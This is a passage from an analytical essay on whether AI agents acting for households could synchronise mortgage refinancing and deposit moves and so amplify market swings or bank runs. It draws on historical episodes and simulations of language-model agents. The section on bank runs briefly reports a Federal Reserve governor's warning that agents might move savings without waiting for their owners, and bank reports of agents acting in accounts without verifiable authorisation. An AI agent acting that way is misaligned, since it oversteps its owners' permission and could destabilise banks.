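Some evidence counts against blaming the fall mostly on portfolio insurance. Ruder (1988), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress that investors' changing view of the economy had triggered the fall. He called selling by institutions the largest direct cause of the opening decline, but blamed the last hour's collapse mainly on panic and a lack of buyers. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that selling in the futures market could have driven share prices down in a spiral. It saw such selling as a brief adjustment to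 lower share values rather than their cause.

Richard Roll's *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) gave further reason to doubt that portfolio insurance alone caused the crash. Share prices fell by more than 20 per cent that month in 19 of the 23 countries he examined, but portfolio insurance was largely an American practice. American prices also took almost two years to regain their peak, whereas a purely mechanical fall should have reversed sooner. Portfolio insurance probably made a large fall larger and faster, but nobody has measured well by how much.

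On Tuesday, trading halted in many shares and briefly in index futures. Prices recovered later that day, after the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash and companies began announcing that they would buy back their own shares. Exchanges later adopted circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall.

### British pension funds in September 2022

Many British employers have promised their staff a fixed pension for life. The amount needed today to fund these promises rises when long-term interest rates fall, because money set aside now will earn less. Pension schemes hedge this risk with long-dated gilts (British government bonds), which gain value when rates fall. To leave money free for shares and other investments, many schemes buy the gilts partly with borrowed money. The industry calls this liability-driven investment (LDI), and most schemes delegate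 it to a handful of specialist managers.

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million from its clients, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts with a duration of 20. If yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about £60 million. The fund then holds £240 million of gilts, but only £40 million of that is its clients' money, so its holdings have risen from three times its clients' money to six times. To get back to three, it must either collect another £40 million from its clients or sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it owns. Selling lowers gilt prices, so every similar fund also has to collect money or sell.

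The clients in this example may well be richer than before, because higher yields also reduce the cost of the pensions they have promised, often by more than the hedge loses. They have enough assets but not enough ready cash.

On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt yields jumped. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described what followed in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 5 October. The four-day rise in 30-year yields was more than twice as large as any since at least 2000. LDI managers warned the Bank that several funds' debts were about to exceed their assets. Lenders could then have seized and sold the funds' gilts, adding to forced sales that might have reached £50 billion, in a market where trading in long-dated gilts averaged about £12 billion a day.

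The greatest danger came from pooled funds, which were shared by many small schemes and made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of LDI. A pooled fund's manager had to ask dozens of clients for cash, rather than the single client behind a large scheme's own fund, and their trustees often needed a week or more to agree and raise the money. Managers who could not wait had to sell. Unlike the delays of slow households, which spread refinancing over time, the trustees' delays made the selling more abrupt because they held up the decision to provide cash that would have prevented it.

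There were few buyers because pension schemes, the main natural buyers of very long gilts, were now selling. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and 30-year yields fell by more than a percentage point the same day. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts when it stopped on 14 October, and had sold them all by mid-January. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling had caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. This implies a loop gain of at least 0.5, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for mortgage hedging in early 2003. The Bank has since called for LDI funds to hold enough spare assets to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

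British pension funds are the closest match to the argument about AI agents, because each scheme had a good reason to hedge and delegated the hedging to professionals. Their heavy borrowing was not necessarily careless, since a scheme that planned for any rise in yields seen since 2000 would have thought its reserves adequate. It could not have known how much other schemes like it would add to the next rise.

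### What separates the harmful cases

| | Mortgage hedging | Chilean fund switches | Portfolio insurance | British pension funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared trigger** | A change in interest rates | An adviser's email | A fall in share prices | A rise in gilt yields |
| **Common rule** | Keep duration near a target | Move to the recommended fund | Sell after falls, buy after rises | Keep borrowing within a limit |
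| **Speed** | Days to months | Days | Hours to days | Days |
| **Other side of the market** | Many professional investors in a very large bond market | A small stock market, but investors abroad for currency hedges | Buyers who could not tell mechanical sales from bad news | Few buyers of long gilts other than pension schemes |
| **What stopped it** | Refinancing waves ran out, and unusual prices attracted other investors | Each wave ended by itself; a law closed the adviser | Promises of cash, trading halts and share buy-backs | Purchases by the Bank of England |

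The size of the group acting together does not explain why the effects differed. About 4 per cent of Chilean savers moved the country's share prices, and portfolio insurers covering 2 to 3 per cent of American shares may have helped to cause the worst one-day fall in the Dow's history. Mortgage hedgers managed far more money but did less harm.

It matters more whether a price move generates further orders. In Chile it mostly did not, because the emails followed recent price trends only loosely. A 1 per cent rise in share prices seldom set off another recommendation, and prices soon returned to normal. In the other three cases, the rule responded to the prices it moved.

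Mortgage hedging had this feedback too, but the hedgers found buyers who could absorb their trades. Bond traders knew about the hedging and could recognise it, and the market for government bonds and swaps was enormous. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also held options, which spared them some of the trading. The British funds had to raise cash within days, in a market where the usual buyers were in the same trouble. In 1987 there were buyers, but they did not know what was behind the selling. In both of these cases, lockstep broke the market when falling prices forced more selling faster than willing buyers could arrive.

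This explanation fits four cases, but several other explanations might fit them too. For instance, both of the worst episodes began with bad news about the economy or public finances, which might have frightened buyers away even without mechanical selling.

### The cases nobody studies

The three comparison cases are well known because something went wrong. Common rules that cause no trouble don't prompt official investigations, so we can't use case histories to estimate how often lockstep is harmless. The histories would look much the same whether one common rule in ten ended in a crisis or one in ten thousand.

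Chile's pension system is a harmless example. It automatically moved savers who made no choice to a safer fund at certain ages, such as from fund B to fund C when they turned 36. Millions of people followed this rule, but their birthdays fell on different days, so they did not all move at once. American target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds suited to the year a saver will retire, may even steady the market. To keep that mix, they sell shares after prices rise and buy after prices fall. *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (Parker, Schoar and Sun, 2023) found that this trading works against market trends.

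The rules that failed had worked for years. Managers had sold portfolio insurance since the early 1980s, and British pension schemes had used liability-driven investment for about two decades. A long record without trouble is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe, because the rule can be harmless until a shock is large enough or enough people have adopted it.

Estimating how often lockstep does harm would require a list of shared rules compiled without regard to what happened next. The 82 Chilean recommendations come closest, since Aldunate and colleagues included every one up to February 2020. The recommendations moved the peso by about half a per cent on average, and the researchers report no breakdown of the currency market after any of them. But all the recommendations came from one firm in one country, and the advice did not depend on the exchange rate it moved.

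## What AI agents would change in refinancing and bank deposits

The third premise of the lockstep argument is that AI agents would make households respond to interest rates faster and more often. Households could respond much faster than they do now, since American and Danish records show that many wait years to refinance when they would gain from it. But agents cannot yet complete a refinancing on their own, so estimates of their effect are forecasts, mostly from firms that do business in the affected markets.

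### What an agent could take over

Watching rates is the easiest task to delegate, and it probably matters most for timing. In the simulation with Danish borrowers, those who were always attentive but disliked the trouble of refinancing either refinanced in the first quarter or never did. Agents that only watched rates and alerted their owners could therefore cause borrowers to refinance at the same time.

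An agent could also compare lenders. According to Morgan Stanley's *How AI Could Simplify the Mortgage Market* (2026), a podcast with two of the investment bank's analysts, fewer than half of borrowers ask more than one lender for a quote. An agent could ask 30 lenders, send them all the same documents and show the household the best offer. Suppose that offer is 0.2 percentage points below the single quote the household would have found by itself. Market rates then need to fall 0.2 points less for the household to reach its refinancing threshold. If agents did this for a million households in the same week, lenders would receive 30 million requests.

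Less paperwork would save households time, and automation might also reduce their fees. Under Agarwal and colleagues' rule, cutting the cost of refinancing a $400,000 loan from $6,000 to $3,000 would lower the household's threshold from 1.12 to about 0.77 percentage points. Smaller falls in rates, which happen more often, would then be enough to start a wave of refinancing.

The last delay is the wait between applying for a new loan and getting it. The average American lender takes 40 to 45 days to complete a mortgage, according to Morgan Stanley, while the largest lenders with the most advanced technology take 12 to 20. Faster completion returns investors' cash sooner but has less effect on hedging, because hedging begins as soon as investors expect the prepayments.

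### What would still slow refinancing

An agent can send a lender its owner's payslips, but it cannot make the owner creditworthy or the home more valuable. Lenders will still check income, debts and the value of the home.

Lenders also have limited capacity. American lenders currently make about $2 trillion of mortgages a year, and made only a little over $4 trillion a year even at the peak of the pandemic boom. At the current pace, the $4 trillion of applications in the opening example would take them two years to process. Lenders would probably raise their prices until enough households gave up or waited. This limits how quickly households can refinance, but AI may ease that limit too. Jeff Adelson, one of the Morgan Stanley analysts, expects lenders to process more loans with the same staff. In past waves, they had to hire in a hurry and later lay people off.

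Banks' resistance to outside agents is a fairly weak obstacle to refinancing. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reported that banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban such agents. But a refinancing agent hardly needs to move its owner's money, because the new lender pays off the old loan. It mostly needs to read bank statements, which many banks are willing to allow and which the owner can download in a few minutes.

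### What Morgan Stanley expects

Morgan Stanley's *The Overlooked AI Disruption in Home Financing* (2026) estimates that over the past 25 years only about 29 per cent of the homeowners who stood to gain from refinancing or otherwise prepaying did so in a given year. Berger and colleagues found a similar figure among borrowers paying more than the market rate, 2.5 per cent a month, which comes to about 26 per cent a year. In Morgan Stanley's base case, AI raises the yearly figure to 60 per cent.

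In the podcast, the analysts predict that investors would demand about 10 basis points more yield on mortgage bonds to make up for faster prepayment. If mortgage rates then fell by one percentage point, the analysts would expect about 40 per cent more refinancing than they now forecast for such a fall. They think most of this is three to five years away, though Jay Bacow, who led the research, said they were "not really sure exactly how this is going to play out".

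Morgan Stanley's figures deserve some checking because the bank has a business interest in this market. It trades mortgage bonds and advises investors who do, and in its summary it promotes AI-driven refinancing as a "multi-year, cross-asset investment theme".

A jump from 29 to 60 per cent a year would double annual refinancing, and the 40 per cent increase may be smaller because it covers several years. At 29 per cent a year, 64 per cent of eligible households would refinance within three years. At 60 per cent a year, 94 per cent would, which is 46 per cent more. Another possible explanation is that some refinancing has nothing to do with rates, as when people borrow more against their home, and faster agents might not increase that. If the first explanation is right, the early response to a fall in rates, which is what matters for lockstep, would grow by much more than 40 per cent.

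The bank also estimates that if mortgage rates fell to 5.5 per cent, AI would add $2.1 trillion of refinancing in a $14 trillion market, which is harder to accept as it stands. A rise from 29 to 60 per cent would produce that much in one year only if about $6.8 trillion of mortgages were worth refinancing. That is almost half the market, which seems high when so many people took out cheap loans in 2020 and 2021. Perhaps the $2.1 trillion builds up over several years or includes people borrowing more. The bank puts the savings in this scenario at $4.3 billion a year for 1.2 million households. If those households accounted for the whole $2.1 trillion, each would owe an average of $1.75 million, so the two estimates must measure different things.

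Even the base case is much milder than the opening example. At a refinancing rate of 60 per cent a year, the ten million households would refinance about $290 billion of their $4 trillion in the first month, compared with about $100 billion at the historical pace. After a year, four in ten would still have their old loans. Academic models in which borrowers refinance without delay give more extreme results. In the Danish simulation, 90 per cent refinanced within a quarter. In the American model of a mortgage that refinances itself, investors demanded a starting rate 1.1 percentage points higher, 11 times the increase that Morgan Stanley predicts for mortgage bonds.

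Adelson named some signs to watch for in the next few years. Borrowers should find it easier to get a real quote without speaking to a loan officer, and mortgages should take less time to complete. Eventually, the same gap between old and new rates should produce more refinancing than it used to.

### A larger loop gain

Faster refinancing would strengthen the hedging loop if investors had to trade more bonds after each move in rates. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect this, predicting that mortgage bonds will become more negatively convex and that investors will want to add more duration as rates fall. They say the result could be "wider swings across housing and rates markets".

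Perli and Sack's estimates for early 2003 give a rough idea of how much wider. They found that hedging multiplied interest-rate moves by between 1.16 and 1.30, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.14 to 0.23. If the loop gain rises in proportion to the amount of refinancing, 40 per cent more refinancing raises it to between 0.19 and 0.32, and hedging then multiplies moves by between 1.24 and 1.48. The table also shows a case in which refinancing rises by the full ratio of 60 to 29.

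| Amount of refinancing | Lower estimate of amplification | Higher estimate of amplification | Total move after a shock of 50 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in early 2003 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 58 to 65 basis points |
| 40 per cent more | 1.24 | 1.48 | 62 to 74 basis points |
| 60 per cent a year instead of 29 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 70 to 96 basis points |

The loop does not run away in any of these cases. Refinancing would have to be roughly four to seven times as responsive as in 2003 for the loop gain to reach 1.

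The table is an illustration and not a forecast, because it leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction:

- Investors hedge changes in duration, not refinancing volume. At 29 per cent a year, a loan worth refinancing lasts about three years on average, and at 60 per cent it lasts a little over one. Both are short compared with a loan that nobody wants to refinance, which can last well over a decade. Doubling the pace therefore shortens duration by much less than double.
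- If agents all follow a careful threshold rule, more of the change in duration happens within a narrow range of rates. The loop gain would then be higher than the table shows inside that range and lower outside it.
- The mix of borrowers was unusual in 2003, when nearly everyone paid more than the market rate.
- The owners of mortgage bonds have changed since then, and so has the market in which they hedge.
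- Overworked lenders would raise their prices, which would cut a wave short.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

AI agents are unlikely to surprise investors, since banks are already publishing forecasts about them. Investors can protect themselves by demanding higher rates on new mortgages. If lenders passed on Morgan Stanley's 10 basis points in full, the interest on a $400,000 loan would be about $400 a year higher at first. This would pay investors for the refinancing they expected, but it would not change how their bonds respond when rates move, so funds would still have to trade to keep their exposure on target. Investors charged for refinancing risk long before 2003, and hedging still amplified moves in rates that year.

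Investors could still prevent a sudden correction by pricing in faster prepayment early. Bacow says their models rely on past behaviour and probably understate future prepayment. If investors discovered this only when rates were falling, they would have to shorten their duration estimates to reflect both lower rates and faster refinancing, then buy bonds to make up the difference. Funds that had already updated their models would have less to buy.

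Prompt refinancing would also clear the backlog of households that should have refinanced long ago. In Denmark, part of each refinancing wave came from many such households noticing at the same time that they could save money. Agents would eliminate that part of the wave by refinancing each loan as soon as it became worthwhile. If rates fell by a tenth of a percentage point a month, a few households would refinance each month and no backlog would form.

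This works only while rates move slowly. A sudden fall of one point pushes a large group of households past their thresholds at once, even without a backlog. One wave could still lead to another. Agents would also have to clear the existing backlog first. Agents can spread quickly, as Muse did, and if a software update enabled a popular one to refinance while many households had loans that were overdue for refinancing, the update could set off a wave without any change in interest rates.

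A more immediate limit is that many borrowers have loans far below the market rate and would gain nothing by refinancing after a one-point fall, however good their agents. Suppose that, relative to the size of the bond market, only a quarter as much mortgage debt is near its refinancing threshold as in early 2003. The loop gain would then be a quarter as large, and even with 40 per cent more refinancing, hedging would multiply rate moves by only 1.05 to 1.09. The one-quarter figure is invented, but the calculation shows that the mix of outstanding loans can matter more than the agents. This protection should weaken over the three to five years in which Morgan Stanley expects agents to spread, as people move house and replace their low-rate loans with higher-rate ones. It would weaken faster if rates fell a long way.

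The loop also depends on investors hedging. If half as many hedged as in 2003, 40 per cent more refinancing would bring amplification to between 1.11 and 1.19, which is lower than in 2003, when there were no AI agents. Hedging was muted in 2013, when the Federal Reserve held a large share of the most sensitive mortgage bonds, which suggests that such a decline is possible in practice. This is the strongest objection to the argument because it holds however quickly households refinance. But it depends on who owns the bonds. The loop would strengthen again if the Federal Reserve, independently of households' agents, reduced its holdings and funds with duration targets bought the bonds.

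### Idle money in bank accounts

Moving savings is easier than refinancing because it needs no valuation or credit check, it costs little or nothing, and the saver can move the money back. Yet many people leave large sums in accounts that pay almost no interest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo alone hold about $1.6 trillion of deposits that pay no interest.

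In September 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents such as Muse could soon change this. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* compares the national average interest rate of 0.1 per cent on checking accounts (everyday accounts for paying bills) with the 3.3 to 5.0 per cent available elsewhere. On $10,000, the difference is $320 to $490 a year. At those higher rates, the three banks' $1.6 trillion would earn $53 billion to $80 billion a year. Not all of the $1.6 trillion could move, because households and firms need some of it to pay bills.

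Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, quotes a base case from the consulting firm McKinsey in which $65 billion of banks' income from deposits worldwide is at risk, part of a total of $75 billion to $160 billion in payments revenue. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* calculates that if only 10 to 20 per cent of European consumers let agents sweep their spare cash into better accounts, banks' interest margins (roughly the gap between what they earn on assets and what they pay for funds) could shrink by 30 to 50 basis points. Lex, in the newsletter essay *AI*, reports a longer-term McKinsey estimate that banks' worldwide profits of $1.2 trillion could shrink by up to 10 per cent over five to ten years.

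McKinsey sells advice to banks about such threats, and Apollo competes with banks for savers' money, so both have reason to emphasize this one. Savers would gain most of what banks lost. The shift would affect other people mainly if banks responded to paying more for deposits by lending less or charging more for loans.

China has already seen something similar without AI. In 2013 the payments company behind Alipay added a money market fund called Yu'e Bao to its app. A money market fund invests savers' cash in safe short-term debt. Yu'e Bao paid 3.96 per cent when ordinary Chinese bank accounts paid 0.35 per cent, and users could move money into it with one tap. According to Lex, it attracted 150 million customers and $93 billion within 18 months. McKinsey puts the total at $268 billion by 2017. Savers do move when moving is easy enough. But the initial inflow averaged only about $5 billion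 a month for the whole country, which gave banks time to adapt. Their margins suffered, and neither account describes a run.

### Whether agents could cause a bank run

A bank can remain sound if it loses its low-interest deposits over several years, but it is in danger if many savers leave within days, because banks lend out most of their deposits and cannot call the loans back at short notice.

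Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $15 billion in cash. A fifth of the deposits belong to households whose agents look for the best rate. When a rival starts to pay 4 per cent, these agents move $20 billion in a single day. The bank is now $5 billion short and has to borrow or sell bonds. If interest rates have been rising, the bonds are worth less than the bank paid for them, so selling them means taking a loss. That may worry other savers and set off a panic. If the $20 billion had left over six months, the bank could probably have replaced it by raising its own rate, although it would have had to pay more on its other deposits too.

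Savers are most likely to move their deposits in this way when rates rise, whereas refinancing waves come when rates fall. Rising rates also lower the value of mortgage bonds and lengthen their duration, which leads investors who hedge to sell. A bank that sold mortgage bonds to pay departing savers would add to that selling.

Agents could also respond directly to news about a bank's safety. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) foresaw tools that instantly move deposits between banks according to the customer's criteria, such as the interest rate or how safe each bank seems. Identity checks might not stop an agent from opening new accounts once the customer has uploaded the required documents. Instructions based on safety are more dangerous than those based on rates, because each withdrawal makes the bank less safe for the remaining depositors.

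EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported a similar warning by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, on 16 November. Barr worried that agents could spot a better yield elsewhere, or a hint that a bank was in trouble, and move savings without waiting for their owners. Banks and their supervisors would have less time to react. According to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, he thought agents could compress a run into minutes.

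Other experts thought this unlikely for now. In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, published on 1 October, Crosman (2026) cited technical hurdles and savers' inertia. Writing a day later for the same trade paper, Vigna (2026) thought Slok might be premature, but not by much (*Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*). Months earlier, bank executives had dismissed the idea of mass switching. In CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026), the head of U.S. Bank called such fears overstated, and the head of PNC expected open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms, to matter more than AI. Both executives have an obvious reason to reassure investors about their deposits.

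McKinsey lists several technical hurdles that it expects to slow agents but not stop them. Rapid transfers between many accounts look like money laundering and can trigger alerts. Many banks still use older payment systems that take time to settle, and it is often unclear who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how banks also have trouble telling a customer from the customer's agent. Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify.

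Unlike refinancing, moving deposits requires an agent to move its owner's money, so banks' restrictions on agents matter much more here. But those restrictions are partly a commercial choice. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) notes that banks are limiting agents while competition for deposits intensifies. A bank that wants more deposits has good reason to let agents bring money in, even if it would prefer to stop them from taking money out. Customers who value their agents may also leave banks that block them.

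Inertia is a weaker safeguard than it looks. It has kept deposits in place because a saver who wants the best rate has to keep making an effort to get it. A saver with an agent makes that effort once, when setting it up. Some people won't do even that, and others won't trust software with their savings, but the rest may never have to think about interest rates again.

Beliūnas (2026) offers a third reason for calm in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, arguing that agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten their deposits, because most of the cash stays in the banking system. That helps the system as a whole, since the bank that receives the $20 billion can lend to the one that lost it. But the bank that lost it benefits only if others are willing to lend, and in a panic they may not be.

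Agents might make some runs less likely. American deposit insurance covers each customer up to a limit at each bank, so savers above the limit have the strongest reason to join a run. An agent could spread a large balance across several banks so that all of it was insured. It would then have little reason to react to bad news about any of them, if it took the insurance into account. It is uncertain whether agents would be that sensible in a crisis. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling bank runs, while language models were less prone to it but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

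## How alike AI agents' decisions are

The fourth premise of the lockstep argument is that AI agents respond more alike than people do. Few consumer agents can move money yet, so the evidence comes from experiments, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models from different companies made much the same choices. In others, copies of a single model split into opposing groups despite having identical instructions.

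### Three sources of likeness

Two agents may make similar decisions because they run the same model, because they have the same information, or because the question has one correct answer and both find it.

Agents that share a model share its tendencies and blind spots. If a popular model overestimates how long households stay in their homes, all agents running on it will refinance too early, while agents on other models may not. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats a shared model as a common exposure that remains however many agents there are. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they show what a common fault could do but not how often one occurs.

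Shared information can make agents' decisions more alike even if their models differ. Agents that take mortgage rates from the same data feed will all act on the same error if the feed is wrong.

Agents that share neither a model nor a data feed can still make the same decision when a problem has one correct answer, just as calculators from rival manufacturers all give 408 for 17 times 24. Two good agents whose owners have identical loans and plans should both apply to refinance at the same market rate, whoever built their models. Human borrowers in that position often act differently from one another, since many refinance at the wrong rate or too late and many others never look into it. Better agents make fewer mistakes, so their decisions will become more alike as they improve, and using a wider range of models would not reduce this similarity.

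Researchers often study models' wrong answers because two models may both be right without having anything else in common. If they keep making the same mistake, they are probably alike in other ways too.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or underlying design, or if both were accurate. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate models may both prefer the wrong answer closest to being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

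AI models make very similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between any two models was 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At the average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research, which may have used more predictable questions. That would exaggerate the gap, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw.

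Ross and colleagues looked for similar overlap in trading. Seven models each decided what to trade in 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then measured how strongly the remainder was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that scored better on general tests of ability. Ability and a shared provider together explained about half of the differences in correlation between pairs, and ability accounted for nearly all of that.

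The unexplained part of a single model's trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging across more models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the unexplained parts of different models' trading. However many agents trade, the unexplained part of their average trading would therefore vary about as much as that of two independent decision-makers.

That figure needs some caution because the unexplained part includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views as well as error. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would make real agents' decisions differ. One unusual model affects six of the 21 pairs, so there is less evidence for the link with ability than 21 independent pairs would provide.

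Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did. The Ross study tested only seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two studies also measured different things, since a trade can be slightly too large or too small, while a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. It is too early to conclude that spreading agents across several developers does nothing. But both studies found that more capable models are more alike, which weakens the protection that using several developers can give.

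### What shared information adds

The false comments in Ross and colleagues' simulated market led its agents to make the same mistake. When comments were neutral, every order from all three models tested moved the price towards its true value. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was lower still for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using several models would have helped little, because the same comments misled all three.

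The agents in this market also started with identical amounts of cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other at about the same time. The researchers identify this as the main reason agents on different models would still act alike. Real owners have different amounts of money, so this part of the similarity comes from the experiment's design.

Web search is a more realistic way for agents to acquire the same information. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios from 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. They scored how similar each pair of clients' portfolios was, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36, so two clients typically had a little over half of their money in the same products. When it had to search the web first, the score rose to 0.43, or about 60 per cent of their money.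 Searching seems to have made the model favour the same current products for everyone. The two smaller GPT-5.4 models showed the same pattern, but the older GPT-4o did not.

Owners can also pass the same information to their agents. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. When a request mentioned uncertainty about the economy, the model recommended more saving and fewer shares. That is reasonable advice for a worried household, but in a recession scare many people would mention the economy in the same week, and their agents could all recommend selling shares.

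Agents can make similar decisions without copying one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models imitated others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. These results are compatible because an agent may pay little attention to what other traders do and still trust the text its developer or owner gives it. Many other agents may receive the same text.

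### Thirty investors in one fund

The clearest evidence on when agents agree comes from *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. They simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could redeem their shares early. Redeeming paid 1 for certain. Staying could pay more, but each redemption left less for those who stayed, because the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

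Suppose staying would pay 1.20 if nobody redeemed. Staying is then the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. If the fund's prospects are so poor that this payoff is less than 1, everyone should redeem whatever the others do. If it is more than about 1.5, everyone should stay. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI in this game. The first was Q-learning, in which simple programs learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The second was a language model, DeepSeek R1-0528. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy of the model, with the same prompt and with randomness set to zero.

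The Q-learning programs and the language models were each unanimous when one choice was clearly best. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs remained unanimous, all switching from redeeming to staying at the same point. The language models split because, although their written reasoning showed that they understood the payoffs, they made different guesses about the other investors. Those that expected the rest to stay also stayed. Others redeemed because they expected caution, thought both choices equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Even the same model made different guesses when there were tiny numerical differences between runs.

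The researchers then hid the fund's true prospects and gave each investor a slightly different estimate of them. All 30 language models now reasoned in the same way, redeeming if their estimate was below a certain level. In one round, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, purely because their estimates differed. This split looks like the earlier disagreement from the outside, but it is much less reassuring because the whole group would redeem if bad news lowered all the estimates at once.

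The Q-learning programs also learned the same mistake, even though they trained separately, because they used the same method. In a version where the fund could default, they kept redeeming until staying was worth about 1.7 on average. Each default lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and they had fewer chances to correct it because they experimented less as training went on. The language models, which calculated average payoffs instead, hardly changed their behaviour.

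Refinancing a loan and moving savings to a bank that pays more interest both resemble the cases in which one choice is clearly best, so agents should be close to unanimous if their owners are in the same position. Withdrawing money because a bank might fail belongs to the middle range, where the result is harder to predict.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated bank withdrawals. In each run, 15 depositors, all copies of one model, decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank would survive if enough of them kept their money in. The researchers tested seven leading models five times each, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs. It failed every time with four of the models.

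These failures are consistent with the split that Anand and colleagues found. Their investors decided once, so some could redeem while others stayed, whereas Fu and colleagues' depositors decided repeatedly and could see the bank's condition in the previous round. The first withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gave the remaining depositors a stronger reason to leave, so agents that disagreed at the start could still end up in a run together. The 77 per cent failure rate is not a forecast for real banks, though, because Fu and colleagues chose finances that left the bank close to the point where a run would destroy it.

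### Simulated stock markets

Instructions can make copies of the same model behave very differently. The main experiments in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) put eight traders, all running GPT-4o, in a simulated stock market for 15 to 20 rounds. One trader might be told to look for undervalued shares and another to profit from price trends. The traders kept to their instructions even when this lost them money.

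In two of the experiments, a share was worth $28. The price rose towards that value when it started at $14, but when it started at $56, it was still far too high after 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira had told two of the eight traders to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which may explain the difference. He warns that similar models with similar instructions could trade alike, but he does not measure how often they did. Most users of a consumer agent would not assign it a role like "optimistic trader", and the developer's standing instructions would be the same for millions of people. The variety among these eight traders is therefore a poor guide to the variety among consumer agents.

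*Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents can behave in many different ways and that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. Similarity among the agents can cause this unpredictability. If they all follow recent prices, a small early movement can determine whether they all buy or all sell. The finding therefore does not show that the agents within a market differ from one another.

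Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, present a simulation in which the chance of two trading agents losing money together rises from 39.2 per cent in calm markets to 79.3 per cent under stress. They describe the simulation as illustrative, and no AI model produced the figures. They started with the two percentages and then chose the settings of a simple formula to match them.

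Most of the increase in joint losses comes from each agent being more likely to lose under stress, not from the agents becoming more alike. The authors assume that each agent has a 60 per cent chance of a loss in calm markets and 85 per cent under stress. Two agents with independent losses would then lose together 36 per cent of the time in calm markets (0.6 × 0.6) and 72 per cent of the time under stress (0.85 × 0.85). The higher correlation the authors assume under stress adds only a few percentage points.

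### Why the results disagree

Randomness in the models is an unlikely explanation, at least for simple questions about one client. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models from five providers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. When they repeated a prompt, the answer changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

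The table compares the main experiments with AI models.

| Study | Agents | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Seven different models | Trade in 64 scenarios | Similar behaviour, especially among abler models |
| Anand and colleagues | 30 Q-learning programs | Redeem or stay | Unanimous when all knew the fund's prospects |
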